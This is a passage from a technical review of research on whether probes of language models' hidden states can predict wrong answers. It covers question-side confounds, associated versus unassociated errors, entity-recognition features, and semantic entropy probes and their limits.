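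Scores near the top of the scale also have less room to improve. On ParaRel's familiar topics, the text encoder, sBERT, scored 17.39 points below the maximum, and the probe closed 35% of that gap. On the new topics, the gap was 42.45 points, and the probe closed 30% of it. As a share of the available improvement, then, the probe's advantage was slightly smaller on the new topics. The 12.79-point difference there is still good evidence that LLaMA's hidden states contain something useful that sBERT's vectors lack, but it doesn't measure how much of the signal is specific to LLaMA.

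### A stronger outside reader

The subtraction also assumes that sBERT captures all the relevant question-side information and nothing about what LLaMA has learned. Both assumptions are doubtful. A small encoder may not represent how obscure a person or film is. Obscurity is question-side information, because a well-read human could judge it without access to LLaMA, so if sBERT misses it, the difference is too large. Any encoder trained on text also learns some of the same facts as LLaMA, which makes the difference too small.

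Replacing sBERT with a full-sized language model deals with the first problem but makes the second worse. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and the larger Qwen3-32B. It predicted each model's errors from its own hidden states at the end of the question, and from the other models' states. On TriviaQA, Gemma's own states beat the best outside model's by 0.018 in AUROC, averaged over layers. For the other three models, the outside states did as well or slightly better. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) likewise reports that the size of the model supplying the hidden states seems to matter more than whether that model wrote the answer.

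Hidden states may contain only the information about correctness that comes from the question itself. But the models also know many of the same facts, so whether one model recalls an answer is a good guide to whether another will. Any two of the main models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. To separate these explanations, Ashuach and colleagues kept the trained probes and tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On TriviaQA, probes using a model's own states now did better than those using the other model's states, by 0.015 to 0.034. In mathematics, they still had no consistent advantage.

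The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter of the way up, which fits the idea that it comes from facts the model retrieves while processing the question. But the advantage is small, and the published figures imply that, averaged over layers, the own-state probes were close to chance on these TriviaQA questions for three of the four models. The selection of questions may also exaggerate the advantage, because wherever the two models disagree, the outside model's recall is misleading evidence about whether the other model is right. Selection can't be the whole explanation, since the same selection produced no advantage in mathematics.

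Competition mathematics allows a more direct comparison, because students' results show how hard people find each problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes on about 4,000 such problems, using hidden states from before the model began its answer. The probes' estimates of difficulty for students had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the difficulty ratings based on those results. Their estimates of the model's own success rate had correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64 with the actual rate, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. So a linear probe can predict how hard people find a problem more accurately than how often the model will solve it.

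The two signals differ, though. For GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on the model's successes predicted its failures better than either the student ratings or a classifier that used only the frequencies of words in the problem. But simple baselines sometimes beat probes on other models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general model, the length of a maths question predicted success on a single attempt better than a linear probe did (0.73 against 0.68).

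### The training cutoff as a stand-in for correctness

Questions about events after a model's cutoff, the date its training data ends, are an easy source of wrong answers, but they are also easy to recognise. If a test set combines well-known older facts with recent events, "before the cutoff" and "correct" become nearly the same label, and a probe can forecast errors by detecting that a question mentions 2025.

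*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* breaks this link with questions about obscure older facts, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger). The answers were probably in the training data, but a small model often gets them wrong. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the questions about well-known older facts, 33% of those about obscure older facts and 19% of those about events after the cutoff.

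The disconfounded test uses only the 296 older questions, so the cutoff can't help the probe. The probe's accuracy there was 84.8%, compared with 52.7% for always guessing the more common label. Other visible differences between the questions could explain some of this gap, so it isn't conclusive evidence of self-knowledge. The study therefore adds four prompt-feature baselines, which are classifiers trained on the same labels without any hidden states. One uses the words and word pairs in the question. Another uses features such as length, year and the number of capitalised words. The third adds the subject area, and the fourth also adds a human label for whether the fact is well known, obscure or recent. The table gives accuracy for the best of the four.

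| Forecast for Qwen3-1.7B | Always guess the commoner label | Best prompt-feature baseline | Probe | Probe's margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, older facts only | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure older facts only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |

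With both controls in place, the correctness signal almost disappeared. The probe's accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between test splits, more than most of its margins, and under repeated sampling its margins on older facts and on obscure facts were consistent with zero. The clearest result was for refusals. That makes sense because refusing is the model's own behavior, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model. The model nearly always began its refusals with the same few words, so the hidden state just before the first token has to contain the information that produces them.

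The probe's margin over the best prompt-feature baseline varies between models, so the results for Qwen3-1.7B can't be generalised to all of them. On class-balanced samples from PopQA, a set of questions generated from Wikidata, the margin was 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. On TriviaQA, the margins were 21.3 and 9.6. Llama refuses far more often, which could have inflated its results, but its margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 when refusals were left out. Size doesn't explain the gap either, since Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B and had a margin of only 5.8 on PopQA. The study suggests that Llama's training may be responsible, because its developers taught it to refuse questions that it had been answering confidently and incorrectly. Nobody has yet tested this by changing only a model's training.

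An automated check flagged 22 of the 400 newest questions for a wrong reference answer or a false premise, but these don't affect the test on older facts. A bigger problem for that test is that many questions come from templates such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?", and questions from the same template can appear in both training and test data. This helps text classifiers at least as much as probes, so the baselines may be stronger here than they would be on more varied questions.

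### Controls for a convincing study

A probe should at least be compared with a strong predictor that sees only the question's text. Outperforming question length is weak evidence if a classifier trained on the words would do as well. It is also better to combine the text features with the hidden states than to subtract the score for one from the score for the other. Researchers can train one classifier on the text features and a second on both, then report the increase in performance. Kirin did this for a small model's answers to logic puzzles. Hidden states from early in the reasoning raised AUROC by 0.153 over the model's token probabilities alone. Adding six facts about the question to the baseline, such as prompt length and the number of proof steps, reduced that increase to 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

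The combined classifier should also be checked to confirm that it uses the text features. Kirin's earlier version compressed 24,576 hidden-state entries together with a handful of text features, which left the text features with about 0.01% of the weight, so it was in effect a probe on hidden states alone. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the text features afterwards fixed the problem.

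Testing the probe on held-out topics shows whether its forecast depends on patterns specific to the training questions. The text baseline has to be tested on the same new topics, as it was on ParaRel, because otherwise a drop in the probe's score is hard to interpret. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the two on new factual datasets, and their probe usually outperformed the text baselines. When questions are made from templates, all questions from the same template should be on the same side of the train-test split.

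Neither control rules out a general sense of difficulty that carries over to new topics. Comparing several answers to a single question does, because the difficulty is then the same for all of them. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why ordinary AUROC can't replace this comparison. If a share λ of the correct-incorrect pairs comes from the same question, then

overall AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

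With one answer per question, λ is zero and the result depends entirely on comparisons between questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) sampled several answers per question, but on average 99.05% of its pairs still came from different questions. One measure of the model's certainty had an AUROC of 0.799 overall but only 0.583 within questions. Probes on early reasoning have had mixed results in comparisons within a question. One that Bulut reconstructed fell from 0.849 overall to chance, while Kirin's ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of pairs.

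A question-only probe gives every answer to a question the same score, so it gets exactly 0.5 in this comparison, even if it has picked up information about the model. The equivalent control for these probes is to keep the question fixed and change the model, as Ashuach and colleagues did. Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test of this kind, comparing two models with different pretraining data, and also found only a small difference.

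## Does the signal mark truth, or only that the model is recalling something?

A signal can be specific to one model without tracking whether its answers are correct. If a model has learned a lot about a person, it processes that person's name differently from a name it has rarely encountered, and it usually answers questions about the person correctly. A probe could therefore score well by detecting that the model is recalling something, whether or not what it recalls is the right answer. To distinguish recall from truth, researchers need cases where the model recalls a real association that is the wrong answer to the question.

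### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall facts. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only those the model completed correctly (here, with "Apple").

In the early layers, the model adds information about the subject to the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name. To see what this state contained, the researchers used it to score the vocabulary, as if the model were about to write the next word there. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens at layer 22 included "NFL" and "quarterback". In the middle and upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Most of this information came from the MLPs. Switching off consecutive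 early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while switching off attention modules cut it by less than 30%.

Attention then carries information to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The relation ("is owned by") arrives before information about the subject. Geva and colleagues showed this by blocking attention from the last token to the subject's tokens, a few layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%.

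Finally, the upper layers extract the one attribute the question asks for. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the final answer was already the top-scoring word in the output of at least one attention module at the last token. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so attention was selecting the attribute and not just copying the most prominent one.

### Errors that come from real associations

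*Dissecting Recall* covers only correct answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, examined whether wrong answers can arise in the same way. Their example is Barack Obama and Chicago, which appear together in many texts. A model can use this association to answer correctly that Obama taught law in Chicago, but the same association can lead it to say he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. (The paper's example of a correct answer says Obama studied in Chicago, but he taught there.) With an unfamiliar name such as Brenda Johnston, the model has little to recall and may simply produce a plausible city.

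Cheang and colleagues call the Chicago kind of error an associated hallucination and the Johnston kind an unassociated one. To sort real errors, they gave two models 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how far the probabilities for the next token shifted. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original distribution P and the new one Q:

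JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

KL(P‖M) is the sum of P log(P/M) over all tokens. The divergence is zero if blocking changes nothing and largest if P and Q put their probability on entirely different tokens. An error counted as associated if its shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
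| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors overall, but the share was much higher for well-known people. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among those with the most page views, the figures were 34% and 14%, so nearly three in ten errors were associated. Users probably ask about popular people more often, which would make associated errors more common in practice than in the full set of prompts.

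The hidden states of associated errors looked much like those of correct answers. Cheang and colleagues compared the states at the prompt's last token using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. By layer 25 of LLaMA, the average similarity was about 0.2 both among correct answers and among associated errors, but about 0.5 among unassociated errors. When little information about the subject reaches the last token, the states stay close together because the prompts share most of their wording.

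The team then trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers. These are the AUROC figures for LLaMA:

| What the detector used | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden states at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
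| Probability of the answer token | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

For Mistral, the last-token probe reached AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.63 on the two kinds of error. An overall AUROC can hide this gap because it averages the two scores, weighted by how common each kind of error is. With LLaMA's scores and mix of errors, it would be 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 = 0.89.

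Teaching the model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to decline 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 prompts it had got right. It then declined 82% of new prompts in the unassociated group but only 28% in the associated group, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among prompts it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new prompts of that kind.

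### Does the sorting produce the result?

Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors for their dependence on attention to the subject, so strong attention to the subject is expected in these errors. They acknowledge this and point to separate experiments in which they corrupted the hidden states at the subject's name and at the last token. These experiments are less independent than they seem, because the subject's hidden state can affect the answer only through attention from later tokens, so corrupting it largely tests the same route again.

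The probe for associated errors was trained on no other kind of error, so it didn't have to rely on a general difference between recalling and guessing. If the last token's state had contained a strong linear signal of truth, the probe could have learned it. Its AUROC of 0.69 suggests that no such signal was easy to find at that token and layer with 2,000 training examples.

But 0.69 is clearly above chance, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.72. Some of the difference may come from a weak signal of truth. The sorting could also produce it, because every associated error has a larger shift than the average correct answer. If half of the correct answers are below that average, a probe that detected only the size of the shift would rank all of them correctly against any associated error. If it did no better than chance on the other half, its AUROC would be 0.75 without any information about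 truth. But the detector that used attention to the subject reached only 0.58, so the sorting is probably not the whole explanation.

The probe may also be using cues in the questions themselves. If LLaMA makes associated errors more often about spouses than about birth dates, for example, a probe can score higher by recognising which relation the prompt asks for. The comparison includes page views but no classifier trained on the prompt's wording. For unassociated errors, page views alone reached 0.87, so much of the probe's 0.93 could come from information about a person's fame. Seo and colleagues found the same problem with topics.

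The results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. For short questions about people's families and birth dates, these probes mostly detect whether the model is drawing on what it has learned about the person. This doesn't rule out that hidden states contain information about truth.

### A familiar name can switch off a refusal

Models don't only contain a signal of whether they recognise a name. They also use it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in the Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds a hidden state h from a large dictionary of directions d:

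h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The vector b is constant. Training keeps most of the weights a at zero, so only a few directions contribute to any one state. Each direction is a feature, and it is active when its weight is above zero.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. To score how well a feature marked known names, they took the share of known names on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown names on which it was active. For features that marked unknown names, they did the reverse. They then chose the features whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest, which ruled out features that worked only for, say, films. The best ones were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active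 on "12 Angry Men" and another on the invented title "20 Angry Men".

Adding the unknown-name direction to the hidden states of Gemma's chat version made it decline nearly every question in a test set about unknown names. Changing the model's weights so that no component could write along this direction sharply reduced refusals. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer. For example, the model declined a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown without this addition but gave a false detail with it.

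These interventions were strong, about twice the length of the hidden state, and their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering still changed whether the model answered, but Roy and colleagues could not use it to correct wrong answers.

The recognition features also affect recall. Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, extract attributes from the subject's name and attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it. Recognition therefore affects the same flow of information that Cheang and colleagues used to sort errors.

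In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked about people, the model refuses to answer by default, but features for known names suppress the refusal. The team approximated the model's MLPs with 30 million features and traced how these features affected one another and the answer. They then tested the traced steps by changing features in the original model. For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but answered "Sacramento" when the team suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California.

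The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. They present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not as a measure of how often it operates.

Together, these findings suggest how a familiar name can lead a model to answer a question when it doesn't know the fact. Suppose a model has read many articles about a scientist, but none that names her mother. When it is asked for the mother's name, the scientist's name activates the features for known names, which suppress the refusal. Attention then draws on a hidden state that contains information about her colleagues, her university and perhaps her sister. The sister's name has the right form for an answer, so the model may give it. Recognition depends on the scientist's name, not on whether the model knows the particular fact requested. Gottesman and Geva's probe has the same limitation because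 it also works from the name alone.

This account is plausible but only partly tested. Cheang and colleagues used base models, which have had no chat training to decline questions, so their results on associated errors can't show whether a suppressed refusal was involved.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in the chat model Gemma 2B that predicted errors among the questions the model did answer. Measured just before the answer began, the feature had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was also active on, for example, a statement that the cause of a fire was still under investigation, so it may represent missing information more generally. But the test combined familiar and unfamiliar names, so some of the score could reflect only whether the model recognized the name.

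### Do different kinds of error look different inside the model?

If associated errors are hard to detect because the model is using real associations, both right and wrong answers should depend on strong associations. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with a different method in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. In their main test, ScientistQA, a model chooses between two scientists based on a description. The researchers replaced a keyword's input vector with an average vector, which removes the word's meaning but keeps its position, and measured how far the model's preference between the two candidates moved. The average shift was 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.50 for correct ones, on a log-probability scale. Replacing neutral words of the same length had almost no effect.

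The clearer difference was in how often keywords conflicted. In questions that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong, 19.3% of keyword pairs pushed the model strongly towards opposite answers, compared with 13.7% in questions it got right. Tong and colleagues then selected 91 errors with a strong conflict and sampled new answers. Neutralising the keyword that favoured the wrong scientist raised the share of correct answers from 37.9% to 52.4%, while neutralising a matched control word left it at 38.0%. So in some cases a single misleading association was keeping the model from giving the right answer.

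Tong and colleagues showed how such associations can form by inventing 100 people and continuing to train three small models on sentences about them, varying how often each person appeared with a particular institution. The more often a pairing appeared in training, the more a mention of that institution shifted the models' answers towards that person, even when the prompt linked both candidates to it. The size of the effect varied widely between models, but its direction was the same in all nine runs. This may help explain why associated errors are more common for popular people, who appear in many more pairings in a model's training data.

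Tong and colleagues also sort errors into four kinds: missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, distraction by the prompt, and unstable answers. They classify each error by the model's behaviour, using six repeated answers to the original question and a separate check of whether the model favours the correct fact. They don't test whether the four kinds have different hidden states, and they report detection scores by question set, not by kind of error. Comparing the question sets gives mixed support for their view that each kind needs its own detector. Their keyword method is meant to work best on distraction, but one of its highest scores, 0.949, was on TriviaQA, where only 11% of errors were distraction errors.

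In their tests on ScientistQA questions where the separate check suggested that Llama knew the relevant facts, the best of three existing hidden-state probes reached an AUROC of 0.73, close to the 0.69 for associated errors. A classifier that used the hidden states for both candidate answers, without changing any keywords, reached 0.894 for Llama, 0.807 for Mistral and 0.762 for Qwen. The method requires a second candidate answer, and the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with Cheang and colleagues. But the results suggest that a low score from a single state can understate how much information the model's hidden states contain about which answer is right.

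These figures come from tests that kept all the questions about each scientist in either the training data or the test data. When Tong and colleagues split the questions at random instead, the score of the probe that had reached 0.73 rose to 0.90. Cheang and colleagues describe random splits and don't mention keeping questions about the same person together. If questions about one person's father and mother were split between the training and test data, Cheang and colleagues' scores for both kinds of error may be too high.

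## Why train a probe to predict how much the answers would vary?

Training a probe on right and wrong answers requires an answer key, and the probe can learn patterns that hold only for the training questions. Researchers can instead train the probe to predict how much a model's answers would vary if it answered the same question several times. A model usually repeats its answer when it has learned a fact and tends to give different answers when it is guessing. Variation is a sign of error that researchers can measure without knowing the right answer.

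### Measuring variation in meaning

Comparing answers word for word would overstate the variation, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a measure that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, looks at distinct meanings instead. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, compute it as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
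2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Find the share p of the answers in each group, and add up over the groups:

H = −Σ p log p

Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times, with five answers of Canberra, three of Sydney and two of Melbourne. Then

H = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

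in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum for ten samples, log 10 or 2.30. If all ten answers are Canberra, there is one group with p = 1, and the entropy is 0. It is also 0 if all ten are Sydney, although every answer is then wrong.

The main drawback of sampling is that generating five to ten answers to each question takes five to ten times as much compute as generating one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the number of samples needed by 41% on average with a Bayesian estimate of the entropy. Once trained, a probe can remove the need for sampling.

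### Training a semantic entropy probe

Kossen and colleagues let a model answer each question greedily and saved its hidden states. They then sampled ten more answers, computed their semantic entropy, and labelled it high or low. They fitted a logistic probe to predict the label from a saved hidden state.

The cut-off between high and low entropy was the value that minimized the total squared distance between each entropy and its group's average. For entropies of 0, 0.2, 1.4 and 1.6, cutting between 0.2 and 1.4 gives a total of 0.04, while cutting between 0 and 0.2 gives 1.15.

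They tried probes at two token positions. A probe at the last prompt token uses only the question. A probe at the second-last generated token also uses the answer, because that token is the end of the answer's text, just before the marker that ends the reply. Neither probe needs an answer key for training, so any collection of questions will do.

For short answers, probes at the second-last token predicted the entropy label with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the question set. Probes at the last prompt token did slightly worse. Some of the highest scores came from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Many of them are yes-or-no questions, which allow few distinct answers, so a probe can predict low entropy just by recognising the format. Entropy labels therefore don't remove the problem of question-side information.

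The probes also seem to detect when added context makes a model's answers vary less. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted chance of high entropy also fell, even though it was trained on questions without passages.

### Does an entropy probe transfer better?

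Kossen and colleagues also trained logistic probes on correctness and compared how well the two kinds of probe detected wrong answers. Within a dataset they were about equal. The entropy probe's average lead in AUROC, multiplied by 100, ranged from −2.0 to 2.8 points across the models and answer lengths tested. On datasets that the probes had not seen, the entropy probe led in all six comparisons, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. (The paper's text describes training on one dataset and testing on the others, but a figure caption describes training on every dataset except the one tested.)

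They suggest that uncertainty is easier to find because it is a property of the model. Correctness also depends on the world and on how well the answer key describes it. An incomplete key, like the one Seo and colleagues found in ParaRel, can mislead a correctness probe but doesn't affect an entropy label. A correctness probe may also rely on topic shortcuts that don't help much on another dataset.

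The argument is plausible, and within a dataset, probes did predict entropy labels better than correctness labels. But a target that is easy to predict within one dataset can still transfer poorly to others, as the yes-or-no questions in BioASQ show. Semantic entropy also depends on the sampling temperature and on the second model that groups the answers, so it isn't purely a property of the probed model.

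Later comparisons have been less favourable. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) trained both kinds of probe on the last prompt token of four models, and *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did the same for seven models. Both papers trained and tested within the same dataset. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer by training on one of six datasets and testing on the other five. Its correctness probe, SAPLMA, was a small neural network. The table gives average AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

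| Test questions | Models | Entropy probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 4 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA | 4 | 0.610 | 0.659 |
| TriviaQA | 7 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| MMLU, open-ended questions | 7 | 0.628 | 0.679 |
| Five datasets not used in training | 4 | 0.526 | 0.574 |

The transfer advantage did not hold in the last row, where both probes were close to chance. The six datasets included mathematics, common sense and reading comprehension, so they differed more from one another than the four factual sets that Kossen and colleagues used. Semantic entropy computed from actual samples averaged 0.62 to 0.67 on the same tests, so even a probe that predicted it perfectly would have missed many errors.

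Papers use the name "semantic entropy probe" for different things. The version in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of error detectors, is trained on labels for correct and hallucinated answers, which makes it a correctness probe. Deng and colleagues identify their probe in the main text only by citing the original method. Their result is evidence against the transfer advantage only if they used entropy labels, as that method did. The advantage may still exist between similar sets of factual questions, but it isn't a safe assumption for new kinds of task.

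### Errors that the model repeats

A drawback of using entropy is that a model looks certain when it gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the model's wrong greedy answer. They tested four models on trivia and science questions, using equal numbers of self-consistent errors and other errors. The table gives the range of AUROC across models and datasets. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct.

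| Detector | Other errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Correctness probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy almost inevitably fails to detect self-consistent errors because of how they are defined. They all have zero entropy in the samples used to identify them, so none can look more uncertain than a correct answer. The drop in performance for correctness probes is more informative, because the definition doesn't refer to hidden states. It suggests that self-consistent errors also resemble correct answers inside the model, as associated errors do, though Tan and colleagues did not test whether the two kinds of error overlap.

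Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly with size, while other errors became much less common. But different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

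Reasoning before answering can also make errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per problem from two Qwen3 models, switching their reasoning mode on and off without changing the weights. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem agree:

C = Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of wrong answers, and n is the number of times a particular wrong answer appears. If three of five wrong answers agree and the other two each differ from all the rest, C is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3.

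With reasoning on, C rose in all ten combinations of model and question set. On the MATH-500 problems, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.297 to 0.487 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the averages with and without it come from different problems. When the comparison was limited to problems on which both modes made at least two errors, C still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems. The errors that remained with reasoning on were therefore harder to detect from disagreement.

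Popular misconceptions are also difficult to detect with semantic entropy. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* measured an average semantic entropy of 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. Both are close to zero, and entropy detected the errors with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

An entropy probe may miss slightly fewer errors than the measured entropy it learns from, because ten samples give only a rough estimate. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time, ten samples will all give that answer 35% of the time (0.9^10), and the measured entropy will be zero. A probe trained on many questions can smooth out this noise and give such a question a middling score. Phillips, Wu and colleagues propose a similar explanation for their finding that a network trained on sampled answers ranked errors better than the spread of the samples did for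 four of seven models on TriviaQA. But if the model really does give the same wrong answer every time, the correct training label is still "low".

Another option is to combine entropy with a correctness probe. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues found that many of Qwen3 4B's answers on TriviaQA, both right and wrong, had zero semantic entropy, while their correctness probe gave these answers a range of scores. Combining the two raised AUROC to 0.910, from 0.844 for sampled entropy alone and 0.888 for the probe alone. For Llama 3.2 3B, the combination scored 0.863, below the 0.884 for entropy alone. Combining an entropy probe with a correctness probe requires no sampling, and on TriviaQA it beat the correctness probe alone by 0.006 to 0.038. Each test used only about 150 questions, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

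### Entropy over programs

Two programs can look different but do the same thing, so semantic entropy for code requires grouping programs by behaviour. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) did this with symbolic execution, which analyses what a program does for whole classes of inputs. They trained small neural networks on the hidden states of three code models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters.

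The probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.89, but their scores correlated at only −0.20 to −0.48 with whether the code passed its tests. The hidden states therefore contained information about how much the programs would vary, but that information weakly predicted which programs would fail.

Rakasi and colleagues then had each model rewrite its program, up to five attempts in all, until the probe's score fell below a threshold. Accuracy fell in five of six tests. On the HumanEval programming tasks it fell by 3.2 to 9.7 points, which is only one to three of the 31 test problems. On 155 harder tasks, two models lost 3 to 4 points and the weakest gained 6. A high score means that another attempt would probably be different, but the difference may not be an improvement.

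### The probability of one meaning

Entropy gives one number per question, so it can't distinguish between the answers. A semantic-probability probe instead predicts the chance that the model would give an answer with a particular meaning. In the example about Australia, the targets would be 0.5 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.2 for Melbourne.

In *Beyond Tokens*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such probes to speed up text generation. They sampled many continuations of a text, grouped them by meaning, and trained a three-layer network to predict the size of a continuation's group from the continuation's hidden states. A small model then drafts each step of the reasoning, and a large model processes the draft. If the probes estimate the probability of the draft's meaning as q for the small model and p for the large one, the system accepts the draft with probability min(1, p/q).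 For q = 0.5 and p = 0.4, it accepts the draft 80% of the time. This method made two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models 2.7 and 2.1 times as fast on average.

That experiment didn't test whether improbable meanings are wrong. Phillips, Wu and colleagues came closer with a network that predicts, from the last prompt token, a probability distribution over the meanings of possible answers. The probability it gave to an answer distinguished the model's own answers from answers to other questions very well (AUROC 0.90 to 0.99), but distinguished right answers from wrong ones poorly (AUROC 0.52 to 0.62). The wrong answers a model gives are often ones it was likely to give, so their probability is weak evidence of an error.

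The spread of the predicted distribution was more useful, with an average AUROC of 0.708 on TriviaQA and 0.623 on MMLU. Training on one dataset and testing on the other lowered the average AUROC by only 0.04 to 0.05, though it was modest to begin with.

### Do hidden states represent next-token entropy?

Next-token entropy applies the formula for semantic entropy to the model's probabilities for the next token. It can be high when the model is certain of the fact but undecided about the wording. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) sorted hidden states from layer 21 of Llama 3.1 70B into bins by next-token entropy and averaged each bin. The averages formed an ordered curve, so the entropy was easy to decode.

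Moving the chat model's hidden states along this curve barely changed the entropy of its output. A separate curve tracked how surprising the latest token was, given the model's earlier predictions. Moving the states along that curve towards higher surprise did raise the output entropy. The model therefore seems to make little use of the entropy signal that a probe would find most directly.

The entropy curves for the model's own replies and for another model's replies were also almost at right angles, even in the same chat format. A probe for next-token entropy trained on a model's own replies might therefore work poorly on text the model didn't write.

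A model's answers can also agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In another experiment, G. and Lindsey gave the base and chat versions of the model eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 replies to each. For all eight requests, the chat version chose the same topic much more often than the base version. The requests have no correct answers, so this agreement reflects a preference the model acquired in chat training. A chat model's answers to a factual question could agree for the same reason, which would make their entropy low even if the model had never learned the fact.

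## What do the answer's own tokens add, and does the probe carry over to other tasks?

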